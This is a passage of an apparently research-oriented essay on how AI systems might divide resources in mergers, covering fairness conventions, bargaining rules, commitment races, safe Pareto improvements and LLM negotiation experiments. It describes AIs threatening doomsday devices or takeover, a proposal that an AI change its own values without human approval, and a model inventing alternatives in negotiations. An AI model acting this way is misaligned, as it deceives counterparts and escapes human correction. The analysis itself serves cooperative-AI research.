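None of this protects an equal split when the parties have unequal power. With the earlier war payoffs of 56 and 24, a B that insists on half always gets 24, while a B that accepts split-the-difference gets 34. Selection would then favour the Bs that give way. Unequal power can therefore erode equal splits even when nobody is sophisticated, though sophistication alone does little to erode them.

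### Binmore's theory of fairness

The economist Ken Binmore built a general theory of morality around this kind of process, most accessibly in *Natural Justice* (2005). People who live together have many stable ways to share the benefits of cooperation, and Binmore thinks fairness norms evolved to let them choose one without fighting over it each time. People can only use a norm to choose among arrangements that each party already has reason to keep to, since nothing outside the society enforces it.

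Binmore thinks people judge fairness by asking what they would agree to if they didn't know which side they would be on. To answer, they have to weigh one side's benefits against the other's, and their culture gives them a rate of exchange. In the short run that rate is fixed. If A and B have war payoffs of 48 and 32, and custom gives B three units of any surplus for every unit A gets, the customary deal is 53-47. Over a longer period, the rate drifts until the deal people call fair is the one they would have reached by plain bargaining, which here is 58-42. People still talk about fairness and use the same procedure, but the procedure no longer changes the division.

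If Binmore is right, whether fairness or power will set the terms of a merger depends partly on timing, because a fairness norm matters most just after circumstances change, before it has had time to adjust.

Farm contracts give the theory some support. The Illinois Cooperative Agricultural Extension Service surveyed tenants in 1995 about how they shared crops with landowners. Terms were nearly uniform within a region and changed sharply at its borders. They roughly followed average economic differences between regions but varied little with the large differences within them, so many individual bargains seem not to have reflected economic fundamentals.

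### How power tilts a norm

In Young's model, the lasting convention fully reflects disagreement payoffs, but a population may take a very long time to reach it. Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, asked which norm two groups are likely to reach first. Their example was academia, where a professor and a graduate student have to divide the work and credit for a joint project.

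They modelled power in three ways, which O'Connor describes in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* One group might lose less if bargaining failed, have more income from other sources, or have a better outside option, such as publishing alone. Each advantage made a group more likely to get a favourable norm. For example, the better a group's outside option was, the less likely it was to get a poor deal.

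This happens because the weaker side learns to give way sooner. Suppose a failed bargain leaves A with 20 units and B with nothing. Against opponents who demand 70, A gains only 10 units by learning to claim 30, while B gains 30. B therefore learns the low demand sooner, and A then learns to take advantage of it. Power makes a favourable norm more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because accidents can still produce a norm that favours the weaker group.

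A few strong members can also improve the terms for a whole group. In simulations by LaCroix and O'Connor, agents who had bargained with powerful members applied what they learned to everyone with the same mark. If AI systems identified each other by developer, a weak system could benefit from the strength of others from the same developer. O'Connor also found that advantages can compound, because a group that gets more in one round has a better disagreement payoff in later rounds.

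Commitment to a relationship has the opposite effect. *Evolution, Investment, and Bargaining* (Robles, 2023) studies partners who can leave for someone new but lose their investment if they do. The more costly the investment, the smaller the investor's share under the lasting convention. A system that invested heavily in becoming compatible with one merger partner could therefore weaken its own bargaining position.

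### When power changes faster than the convention

Suppose two developers, A and B, run many systems that bargain over lots of 100 units, and a conflict over any lot would destroy 20 units. At first the two are equally strong and share each lot equally. Then A's chance of winning a conflict rises by one percentage point a month. A's war payoff, the amount it can expect from a conflict, starts at 40 units and rises by 0.8 units a month. Split-the-difference always gives A 10 units more than its war payoff. The table compares a convention that keeps the equal split with one that shifts half a unit a month towards A.

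| Months | A's war payoff | Split-the-difference for A | Fixed convention | Slow convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 49.6 | 59.6 | 50 | 56 |
| 24 | 59.2 | 69.2 | A refuses | 62 |
| 36 | 68.8 | 78.8 | A refuses | A refuses |

The fixed convention protects B for a year. By the end of that year, B is getting almost 10 units more per bargain than split-the-difference would give it. The protection disappears as soon as A's war payoff passes 50. The slow convention lasts about 33 months. By Young's reckoning, an equal split also gets easier to dislodge during the first year. With samples of 100, the number of mistaken claims needed to make B concede falls from 11 to 6.

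Binmore's theory correctly predicts the direction of change in this case, but the change need not be smooth. When the old convention fails, the parties have no new one ready. B could offer A just enough to prevent a fight, as deal-me-out would suggest, or A could demand that much plus an equal share of the surplus. Some bargains may fail while they work out which rule applies. The risk of conflict may therefore be greatest after a long period in which the equal split seemed secure.

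### One merger or many bargains

A single, irreversible merger lacks most of what drives these models.

| Assumption | Single merger | Many copies that bargain often |
|---|---|---|
| Bargainers learn from repeated encounters | No, except from earlier, smaller deals | Yes |
| Occasional mistakes are affordable | No | Usually |
| Successful behaviour spreads | Too late to affect this deal | Yes, if developers copy it |
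| Sophistication has a cost that matters | Hardly, given the stakes | Possibly |
| The terms can adjust later | No | Yes |

Two systems planning to merge will do so only once, so they can't learn from trying a 51-49 split a hundred times. Any convention that influences them must have come from somewhere else, possibly from bargains over much smaller stakes. The advantage that Abreu and Sethi found for simple rules also depends on saving a little calculation in each of many bargains, and a system dividing everything it owns would readily do the extra calculation. The case for respecting a convention then depends on what each side expects in that one encounter, including whether the other might really be obstinate.

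Populations of copies fit the models better than people do, and they could bargain much faster. In one setting that Axtell and colleagues tested, ten agents with memories of 18 encounters needed about a million periods to get from the wasteful mixture to equal sharing. The researchers thought that was out of reach for human societies, but AI systems making one bargain a second would take less than 12 days.

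Longer memories could cancel out that speed. With memories of 13 encounters, the same change took a little over 100,000 periods, about ten times as long as with memories of eight. If every five additional encounters kept multiplying the wait by ten, memories of 38 encounters would stretch it to ten billion periods, or more than 300 years at one bargain a second. Systems that kept complete logs might keep an early convention almost indefinitely, whether or not it was fair.

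Unlike people, copies can also all be changed at once by their developer. In the three-demand model, a weaker group escapes a 70-30 norm only if enough of its members start claiming half around the same time. A developer could arrange that with a single update. The stronger side's developer could just as easily abandon an equal norm by having every copy demand 70. If both developers did this, the many copies would amount to two bargainers. Groups of language models have formed conventions in some experiments, but any conventions these copies formed would last only until one of the developers chose to test them.

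A merger between two such populations would stop any drift still under way. In the example of the two developers, a merger after 12 months under the fixed convention would permanently give B's goals half of everything. If they waited one more month, A would refuse those terms.

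## What happens when merging systems hold different ideas of fairness?

In that example, the developers' systems had all learned the same equal split. Systems trained separately might have different conventions. Suppose A, which can expect 48 units from war, thinks split-the-difference is fair and asks for 58. B, which can expect 32, thinks an equal split is fair and asks for 50. Both would do better under either division than in a war. But if each refuses anything less than its own rule gives it, they fight and together lose 20 units, although neither was trying to take advantage of the other.

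When merging systems disagree about what is fair, one of them could give way. But a system known for giving way to sincere believers would soon meet others that only pretended to believe their terms were fair. The difficulty is reaching a deal without rewarding any system for adopting a self-serving idea of fairness.

### Unfair deals that cost both sides

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a way to handle disagreements about fairness in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, two players play a prisoner's dilemma four times. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, they get 12 each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect. The players can read each other's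 source code, so they can make binding deals without a court.

You read the other player's code and find that it will cooperate in three rounds if you cooperate in all four, which gives you 9 and the other player 14, or (9, 14). Otherwise it will defect every time. Accepting would earn you 9 instead of 8, but Yudkowsky thinks you should refuse. If you would accept (9, 14), anyone who could read your code would offer you that and never (12, 12).

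Suppose the other player sincerely thinks that (12, 12) favours you and that (11, 13) would be fair. (The game can't produce exactly those payoffs, but they illustrate the idea.) If you accepted (11, 13), you would give others a reason to skew their ideas of fairness. But you could safely accept (10, 11), because the other player would get 11 instead of the 12 it could have had by agreeing with you. The other player can also safely accept (10, 11), because you would get less than the 11 it thought you deserved. Both of you would do better than the 8 you would each get without a deal.

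Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would at the point you consider fair. He suggests preparing a list of such deals, for example (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), and stopping well before the no-deal payoffs. The other player prepares its own list, and the two lists should overlap unless one player has a very skewed idea of fairness.

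The penalty has to account for what the other side can do elsewhere. Suppose you sell a buyer only half the paperclips it wants because it insists on an unfairly low price. The buyer loses nothing if the shop next door makes the same offer, because it can buy the other half there. A system that could make reduced deals with several merger partners might escape the penalty in the same way.

### Refusing at random

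When two systems have no deal like (10, 11) available, a later form of the rule gets the same effect by sometimes refusing an unfair offer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had nearly reached this rule by suggesting that you accept (11, 13) with 80% probability. The other player would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get from (12, 12). If you accepted with a slightly lower probability, it would do worse by making the unfair offer than by offering (12, 12).

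Suppose 10 each is fair, both sides get nothing without a deal, and the other side offers 15 for itself and 4 for you. If you accept with a probability just under two-thirds, the other side expects slightly less than 15 × 2/3 = 10, so it would have done better to propose the fair deal. You expect about 2.7, compared with nothing if you always refused.

In general, let F be what you think the other side deserves, D what it demands and d what it gets without a deal. You accept with a probability just under

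(F − d) / (D − d)

The other side's expected payoff is then just under F, however much it demands. A larger demand lowers the chance of acceptance by enough to cancel the gain, so the other side gains nothing by claiming a self-serving idea of fairness. The table shows this for a $10 split when you consider $5 each fair.

| Other side's demand | You accept with probability | Other side expects | You expect |
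|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | just under 83% | just under $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | just under 71% | just under $5 | $2.14 |
| $9 | just under 56% | just under $5 | $0.56 |

When the other side demands too much, it loses almost nothing, but you can lose nearly everything. A penalty this small also fails to deter such demands if a few people accept any offer. If one in ten does, a demand of $9 earns $9 from them and almost $5 from everyone else, an average of about $5.40. To make that demand unprofitable, the other nine would have to accept it less than 51% of the time. Yudkowsky saw the same problem with his original version and said the penalty had to be steep enough to outweigh what a few exploitable agents would give away.

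The rule doesn't favor any idea of fairness, but how often each side must refuse depends on bargaining power. If B proposes 50-50, A thinks B deserves only 42, so A accepts with a probability just under (42 − 32)/(50 − 32), or five-ninths. If A proposes 58-42, B thinks A deserves only 50, so B accepts with a probability just under (50 − 48)/(58 − 48), or one-fifth. B has to refuse about four times in five because a refusal still leaves A with 48 units, only 10 fewer than it proposed. If A could get more than 50 units by fighting, B could not hold it to an equal split even by refusing every time.

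### What each side thinks the other deserves

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong suggested a rule that wastes less. Each player states what it thinks is a fair division, and each then receives what the other player said it deserved. In Yudkowsky's example that gives (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). Neither player can gain by exaggerating its own claim, because that claim doesn't affect its own payoff.

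The table shows what A and B would expect under each rule, ignoring the small extra penalties.

| How they handle the disagreement | A expects | B expects | Units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist on their own rule | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| A proposes 58-42, B refuses at random | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| B proposes 50-50, A refuses at random | 49.1 | 42 | 8.9 |
| Armstrong's rule | 50 | 42 | 8 |

Critics answered that Armstrong's rule lets each side punish the other without losing anything itself. B gets 42 whatever it says about A. It could say that A deserves 48 instead of 50, or threaten to say so unless A raised its estimate of what B deserves. One commenter called agents "pirates" if they choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff doesn't change. Even a tiny penalty of Yudkowsky's kind deters pirates, because they lose something whenever they give the other side less.

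Another commenter pointed out that Armstrong's rule is Yudkowsky's with the penalty set to zero. A larger penalty gives others a stronger incentive to accept your idea of fairness, but it wastes more when they honestly disagree. The commenter thought zero would be best for agents that had reliably committed never to give in to blackmail. The defender of the pirates objection called punishment "training wheels" and agreed that sufficiently intelligent agents that could read each other's decision procedures would need almost no penalty.

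Another proposal was to give the wasted units to a third party, who would collect 8 in the table. This would require some protection against bribery, since A could pay the third party for a refund. The proposal also fails if everyone has to be part of the same deal, as in a merger of all the leading systems.

These rules all take each system's idea of a fair split as given. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" solution to the problem of finding the fair split and asks how an agent should act once it has one. The rules would work just as well for a system that sincerely thought it deserved 90%. They do give both sides an incentive to agree on what is fair, since both lose more the further apart their ideas are. They therefore strengthen whatever convention is already common, whether or not it is an equal split.

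### Nonexploited bargaining and the ROSE value

A 2017 post, *Cooperative Oracles*, turned Yudkowsky's proposal into a formal procedure called nonexploited bargaining, which works for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes that it doesn't consider exploitative. The procedure keeps only the outcomes in every player's fair set, then picks one for which no other remaining outcome is better for everyone. To guarantee that at least one outcome remains, each player must have an unexploited response to anything the others might do, and that response can't jump when their behaviour changes slightly.

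One of its examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get less than 0.8 by a tenth of that shortfall. If both end up with u, then u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u), so each gets about 0.77. Armstrong's rule would give them 0.8 each. If each player had only refused to let the other get more than itself, they would have cooperated fully and received 1 each.

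The procedure treats all fair sets alike, including those of pushovers. Suppose one player considers any outcome fair if it cooperates, and the other objects only to getting less than its partner. Then any level of cooperation by the second player passes the test, and the procedure picks one of these outcomes arbitrarily.

All of these rules take the no-deal payoffs as given, so a party can still gain by finding new ways to hurt the other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* looks for a way around this problem in the CoCo value, the rule that divided the hot dog sellers' earnings. The same line of work led in September 2022 to the ROSE value, which doesn't change if players are also given buttons that destroy value, however powerful. This weakens the power to threaten destruction but doesn't make shares equal. A critic objected that if a baker can only give Alice a loaf or throw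 it away, the ROSE value gives him one cent for it. To make a living, he would have to agree on a price before baking. The author also conceded that some conditional threats still worked, and a game can have several ROSE points, so players may disagree about which to use.

### Learning agents with different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when separately trained agents meet. They call it "normative disagreement" when parties who want to cooperate come into conflict because they have different principles for choosing among the good outcomes. They represent each principle as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome from both players' payoffs.

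The simplest test was a repeated game in which two players each choose between B and S. If both choose B, they get 4 and 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. A welfare function that adds up the payoffs favours B, with a total of 5 against 4. One that maximises the lower payoff favours S. The Nash welfare function, which maximises the product of the average payoffs, favours tossing a coin between the two, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5. In a symmetric version, where the players get 3 and 2 from one shared choice and 2 and 3 from the other, every welfare function that treats the players alike selects the coin toss.

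Welfare functions rule out some outcomes. For example, no impartial welfare function ranks payoffs of (1, 11) above (15, 10). Such functions narrow the dispute to reasonable principles but don't settle which one to use.

In the second new test, a red agent and a blue agent collected coins on a grid. They could take a "cooperation" coin only by reaching it together, and only the agent of the matching colour could take a "disagreement" coin. Always taking the cooperation coin maximised the agents' total reward but benefited one more than the other. A fairness rule that penalised inequality would sometimes let the agent that benefited less take a disagreement coin.

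Stastny and colleagues compared these bargaining games with two standard games that each have one obvious way to cooperate. They used one learning method that accounts for how the opponent learns, and another that cooperates according to a chosen welfare function and punishes defection. In the standard games, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did somewhat worse even when they shared a welfare function, and much worse when they didn't. In the coin game, some agents mistook a partner's fairness rule for cheating and punished it.

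The first learning method had no explicit welfare function, yet different training runs on the B-or-S game settled on different efficient outcomes. When the researchers paired agents from these different runs, the agents failed. Separate developers could therefore produce agents with incompatible norms without choosing those norms.

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues built "norm-adaptive" agents that accept a set of welfare functions. If such an agent detects that its partner follows a different function, it picks again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour it still classifies as defection. In the B-or-S game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common.

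But flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts either function will end up following whichever one a rigid partner insists on. The payoffs in the B-or-S game show how this affects the decision to be flexible.

| | Player 2 accepts only S | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts only B | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| Player 1 accepts either | 2 and 2 | about 3 and 1.5 |

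Each player does best to hold to its own idea of fairness if the other will adapt, and to adapt if the other won't. Norm-adaptiveness can therefore prevent a breakdown, but it benefits the less adaptable side, whether that side wants equality or the larger total.

The 2021 agents were simple programs, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the trade-off doesn't depend on how capable the agents are. Several of the researchers worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case risks from AI and has since looked for ways to limit the damage when negotiations fail.

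### Racing to commit

If the flexible side loses, each side has a reason to become rigid first. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten others they expect to give in and will themselves give in to a credible threat, whoever started the trouble.

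Going first here means committing before learning what the other side has committed to, whether or not that happens earlier in time. An agent that learns the other side's commitment will adjust to it, so each agent has a reason to commit before thinking very hard about its opponents. If both do so, they may lock themselves into incompatible demands.

*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which both sides are trying to be fair. Two AIs each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

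Those rules clash only when each system holds the one that favours it. In the earlier example, where A had square-root utility and B had linear utility, Nash gave A 33% of the resource and Kalai-Smorodinsky gave it 38%. If A held to Kalai-Smorodinsky and B to Nash, they would demand 38% and 67%, which can't both be met. If they swapped rules, they would demand 33% and 62% and leave 5% unclaimed. War is a danger only in the first case, but there it would be enough for the combined demands to exceed the resource by a fraction of a percentage point.

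As in Fearon's model, the side that moves first could take almost the whole surplus. A would get nearly 68 units if it moved first, and B would get nearly 52 if B did. Speed therefore matters more than fairness, but power affects whether trying to move first is worth the risk. Suppose some systems would fight rather than accept less than half, and the rest would accept any offer better than war. A can safely get 50, or it can commit to demanding almost 68 and risk getting only 48. The risk is worth taking unless more than about 90% of systems would fight. B could gain 2 units or lose 18, so the risk is worth taking only if fewer than about 10% would fight.

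Kokotajlo considered the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats. He replied that an AI could make a commitment binding by changing its own code, and that some AIs might be harder to retaliate against than people. He wasn't certain that the problem would be serious.

Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents would be caught in such a race. If someone has committed to taking $6 out of $10, he would accept with a probability slightly under five-sixths, no matter when they committed. They would then get less than the fair $5 on average, so committing early would gain them nothing. He admits, though, that he can't derive this behaviour from a general theory of decision-making. It also deters only opponents that foresee it. A system that committed to $6 because it expected most others to give in won't back down when it meets one that sometimes refuses, so some of those meetings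 will leave both sides with nothing.

Other proposed solutions have had mixed results. One would make every commitment binding only after a fixed period, so that the parties could first withdraw any that clashed. The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* initially argued that an agent could protect itself by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the method might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

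### Making failure less costly

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 plan accepts that negotiations may fail. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni points out that even AIs that can make conditional commitments might lock in incompatible demands, because each may fear that the other would exploit any promise to back down.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they began with. They agree beforehand to make a breakdown in bargaining less harmful, but still bargain as if it were as harmful as before. They don't have to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, since two champions could settle a dispute without a battle between their armies.

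In his clearest example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both keep their demands, but if the talks fail, each tries to take over without using doomsday devices. Both are then better off than if the device had gone off.

A system can instead give its successor a surrogate goal, something new that the successor cares about slightly more than its original goal, such as preserving a worthless pile of rocks. If the successor is just as likely to give in to threats against the rocks, and such threats take slightly fewer resources to carry out, an opponent will threaten the rocks instead. Carrying out the threat then does no harm to the original goal. A surrogate goal doesn't reduce what a threatener can extract, so the ability to make threats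 remains an advantage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar one.

DiGiovanni claims that these arrangements preserve bargaining power, which is true as long as the parties' demands stay the same. Suppose A and B agree to simulate any war and honour the result. The simulation destroys nothing, so A expects 60 units from it and B expects 40, compared with 48 and 32 from a real war. A now prefers the simulated war to the 58 units it considered fair. If both know about the simulation before they set their demands, 60 and 40 become their new disagreement payoffs, and 60-40 is the only division that both will accept. Avoiding a real war would have saved 20 units for a fairness convention to divide, but avoiding a simulated one saves nothing,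 so the division depends on power alone.

The agenda proposes two conditions to prevent this. Under "participation independence", a party demands what it would if the other side hadn't joined the arrangement. "Foreknowledge independence" is stricter and requires the party to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. A party that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected no safety arrangement, meets the first condition and fails the second. In the example, A would have to keep accepting any division it would have accepted under the threat of real war. DiGiovanni calls it an open question which condition other parties would insist on.

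Each side must also want to join. The parties might prefer different safe improvements and end up bargaining over those instead. DiGiovanni reports that a 2024 paper he wrote with colleagues gives conditions under which every party would choose the same arrangement. That arrangement guarantees each party at least what it would have received by fully accepting the other's demand. If A demands 58 and B demands 50, A is guaranteed at least 50 and B at least 42, the same amounts as under Armstrong's rule.

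The objection to Armstrong's rule also applies to one version of the 2024 method, which offers the guarantee unconditionally and so leaves a party with little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional would fix this but has not yet confirmed it formally. The result also assumes that the parties commit independently and can verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. Finding a suitable arrangement can also be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies three settings and gives efficient ways to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists in some cases, but shows that other cases are NP-hard, which means no known method solves them efficiently in general.

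Surrogate goals may work only if a system adopts them before making its other bargaining commitments. A developer could also rule them out by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it can't reach any humans.

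The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that outside experts at a February workshop urged the group to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The agenda therefore includes looking for models that endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. DiGiovanni's early impression, which he calls anecdotal, is that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

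## Do language models carry equal-split conventions, and do they keep them when power is unequal?

The plan to seed training data with bargaining rules works only if future systems keep the rules they learn. Dawn Drescher proposed the plan in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* and argued about this in the comments with another forum member, Garrett Baker. Baker replied that a superintelligence would not need human help with bargaining. *All of Dawn Drescher's Comments + Replies* collects the exchange.

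Drescher answered that assuming perfect play was once the only way to draw firm conclusions about advanced AI, but that training models like GPT-4 now provides evidence too. Drescher expects future systems to be about as fallible as the US Department of Defense, though in different ways. If people do let AI choose the bargaining rule, Drescher would first train it to reflect on how it bargains and to look for gains from trade instead of ways to exploit others.

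Both views predict that equally strong systems will split equally, because bargaining without a convention would also give each side half. They differ when one system is stronger. If Drescher is right, systems should keep a learned rule at least while both sides gain from it, even after longer reasoning, and systems with similar training should apply the same rule. Baker's view implies that each side's share will depend on what it could get without a deal, and more closely so as systems become better bargainers. But a very capable system might also conclude that following a common convention is its best strategy, so an equal split between unequal systems would not by itself prove Baker wrong.

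### How many systems would have to insist on half?

Drescher guessed that developers might have to train more than a third of AIs to use a rule, or perhaps only those from the most prominent projects. The number needed depends on how well the stronger side could do without a deal. Suppose A and B play the Nash demand game for 100 units, and a fraction q of the systems in B's position always claim 50 while the rest claim 40. A can safely claim 50, or it can claim 60 and get only its disagreement payoff, d, whenever it meets a system that insists on half. Claiming 50 is better for A if

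50 > 60 × (1 − q) + d × q

which means that q must be above 10/(60 − d).

| A's disagreement payoff | Fraction of systems that must insist on half |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 33% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 48 | 83% |
| 50 or more | No fraction is enough |

About a third of systems would have to hold the rule if A could get 30 units without a deal, and more than four-fifths if A could get 48, the war payoff in the earlier example. A much smaller minority could be enough if the parties can keep bargaining after a clash, as in Abreu and Gul's model, provided no other systems insist on a different share.

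In both cases, the systems must refuse offers of less than half. Training them to offer half would do little to protect the convention if they also accepted much less.

### Half as a gift

Language models often choose an equal split when nothing forces them to. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had eight models play the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide points. They told each model that it had 100 points, that its partner had none, and that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain, and asked how many it would give. Each model played 100 times. Four models answered directly, and four were reasoning versions, which work through a problem at length before answering.

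| Developer | Direct model | Average gift | Reasoning version | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 49.6 | o1 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 48.8 | R1 | 27.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | The same model with extended thinking | 32.1 |

GPT-4o gave its partner exactly half in 99% of its games. The partner could not refuse, retaliate or go elsewhere, so the partner's bargaining power cannot explain the equal split.

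Li and Shirado also asked each of these models for the smallest offer it would accept in an ultimatum game. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave average answers of 9 or 10 points out of 100. Two such models might split equally with each other out of generosity, but a selfish partner that knew their limits could offer them far less. They are therefore not the stubborn systems that the calculation above requires.

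Giving half also doesn't reliably predict other kinds of cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its points but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while GPT-4o cooperated in 95.

Equal division seems less common when the two sides need different things. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents with different projects requested quantities of shared resources over several rounds. Both agents requested the same amount in only 12.5% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so most often, in 15.9% of rounds, compared with 12.7% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 10.7% for GPT-5 Mini. In almost half of the equal rounds, the agents missed a jointly better outcome. The paper attributes equal requests to a socially acceptable shortcut that saves the agents from finding out what each of them needs. If so, the convention would only weakly constrain a merger, since two systems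 dividing everything they own would have good reason to find out what each needs.

### When a better alternative is available

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested whether models defend what they could get without a deal. One model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. The first asked for a plan, the second chose one plan to propose, and all three voted. If any voted no, each group received a fallback payoff.

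Ali ran 60 of these games with Qwen3-Next-80B, using two versions of the proposer in each, which produced 120 offers. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped every group. Each of the other 83 would have left one group with fewer points than its fallback payoff, and that group's representative always voted no. Navarro and Veszteg's hen experiment showed that people are less strict.

The proposers were much worse at anticipating these refusals. They saw all the payoffs, a colleague's request for a plan that would help everyone, and a reminder that they needed three yes votes. Two of the four plans would have helped everyone, so a random choice would have picked one of them about half the time. The proposers did so in only 6 of the 60 games. When Ali also showed them how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. The power argument depends on each side being able to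 forecast what the other will refuse, and this model often failed to do that even when it could see all the payoffs.

In an earlier study with GPT-4.1, the voting rule determined whether the weakest group had any protection. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each came at some group's expense. When the vote had to be unanimous, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. Three AI systems planning a merger might behave the same way if two of them could impose terms on the third.

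Some models respond much less sensibly when they have to judge their leverage from a description. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, but each knew only its own limit. A price of $230,000 would divide the gain equally, and that was the median price among people. Each model played 100 negotiations against a copy of itself, and in free conversation the models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, all in the buyer's favour.

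Shah and colleagues then gave one or both sides a stronger or weaker position. If power set the price, a strong seller would get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer would pay a lower price than a weak one. The table shows the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompt also described the house and its neighbourhood.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
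|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

Only GPT-4.1 mini's prices moved in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's strength changed. o4-mini's prices moved in the opposite direction in both comparisons. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini kept giving the whole gain to one side, regardless of which side was stronger. These results fit neither an equal-split convention nor division by power. They are also hard to interpret, because each scenario changed both a party's alternatives and its time pressure.

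The models sometimes tried to look stronger than they were. In the original house negotiations, o4-mini invented an alternative to the deal 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

Power can also come from the order of moves. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), every completed trade created the same total gain, so agents could only change how they divided it. When there was little time to bargain, giving both agents full information increased the first mover's share. Full information could make agreement more likely but the division less equal. When only one agent had exact information, that agent could still get less than the uninformed one if it moved second. Unlike Roth and Malouf's human players, the models did not all respond to information in the same direction.

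Together, these studies seem to be better evidence that the models bargain with uneven skill than that they hold to equal splits. The models used an advantage when the rules made it easy to see, but often missed one that took judgement to recognise. Baker would expect better bargainers to miss fewer of these advantages. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models did not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, which is a poor test of that claim.

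### What longer reasoning removes

All four reasoning versions in Li and Shirado's experiment gave less than the direct models, and each difference was statistically significant, but the pattern varied by model. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16% of its games. Since its overall average was 42 points, it must have averaged 50 in the rest, and the reported spread of its gifts fits a mixture of half and nothing. Longer reasoning seems to have made o1 occasionally abandon the equal split rather than give slightly less each time. DeepSeek-R1's gifts clustered around 28 points and Claude's around 32, so those models usually gave close to a new fixed share.

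Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason for longer in a public goods game. Four players each had 100 points, which they could keep or put into a pot that the experimenters doubled and divided equally among all four. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also made contributions much rarer. However, GPT-4o had written the reasoning steps itself, and one sequence ended with an instruction to ensure self-interest, so some of the drop may have come from that added goal rather than from the longer reasoning.

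Reasoning had no such effect in a game where players gain by following a convention. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the bargaining table, a board with disks of different values. Two players separately assign each disk to themselves or to the other player. If their choices match, the chosen player gets the disk's value; otherwise, both lose 20% of it. A cooperative player gives each disk to whoever is closer, while a greedy one claims them all.

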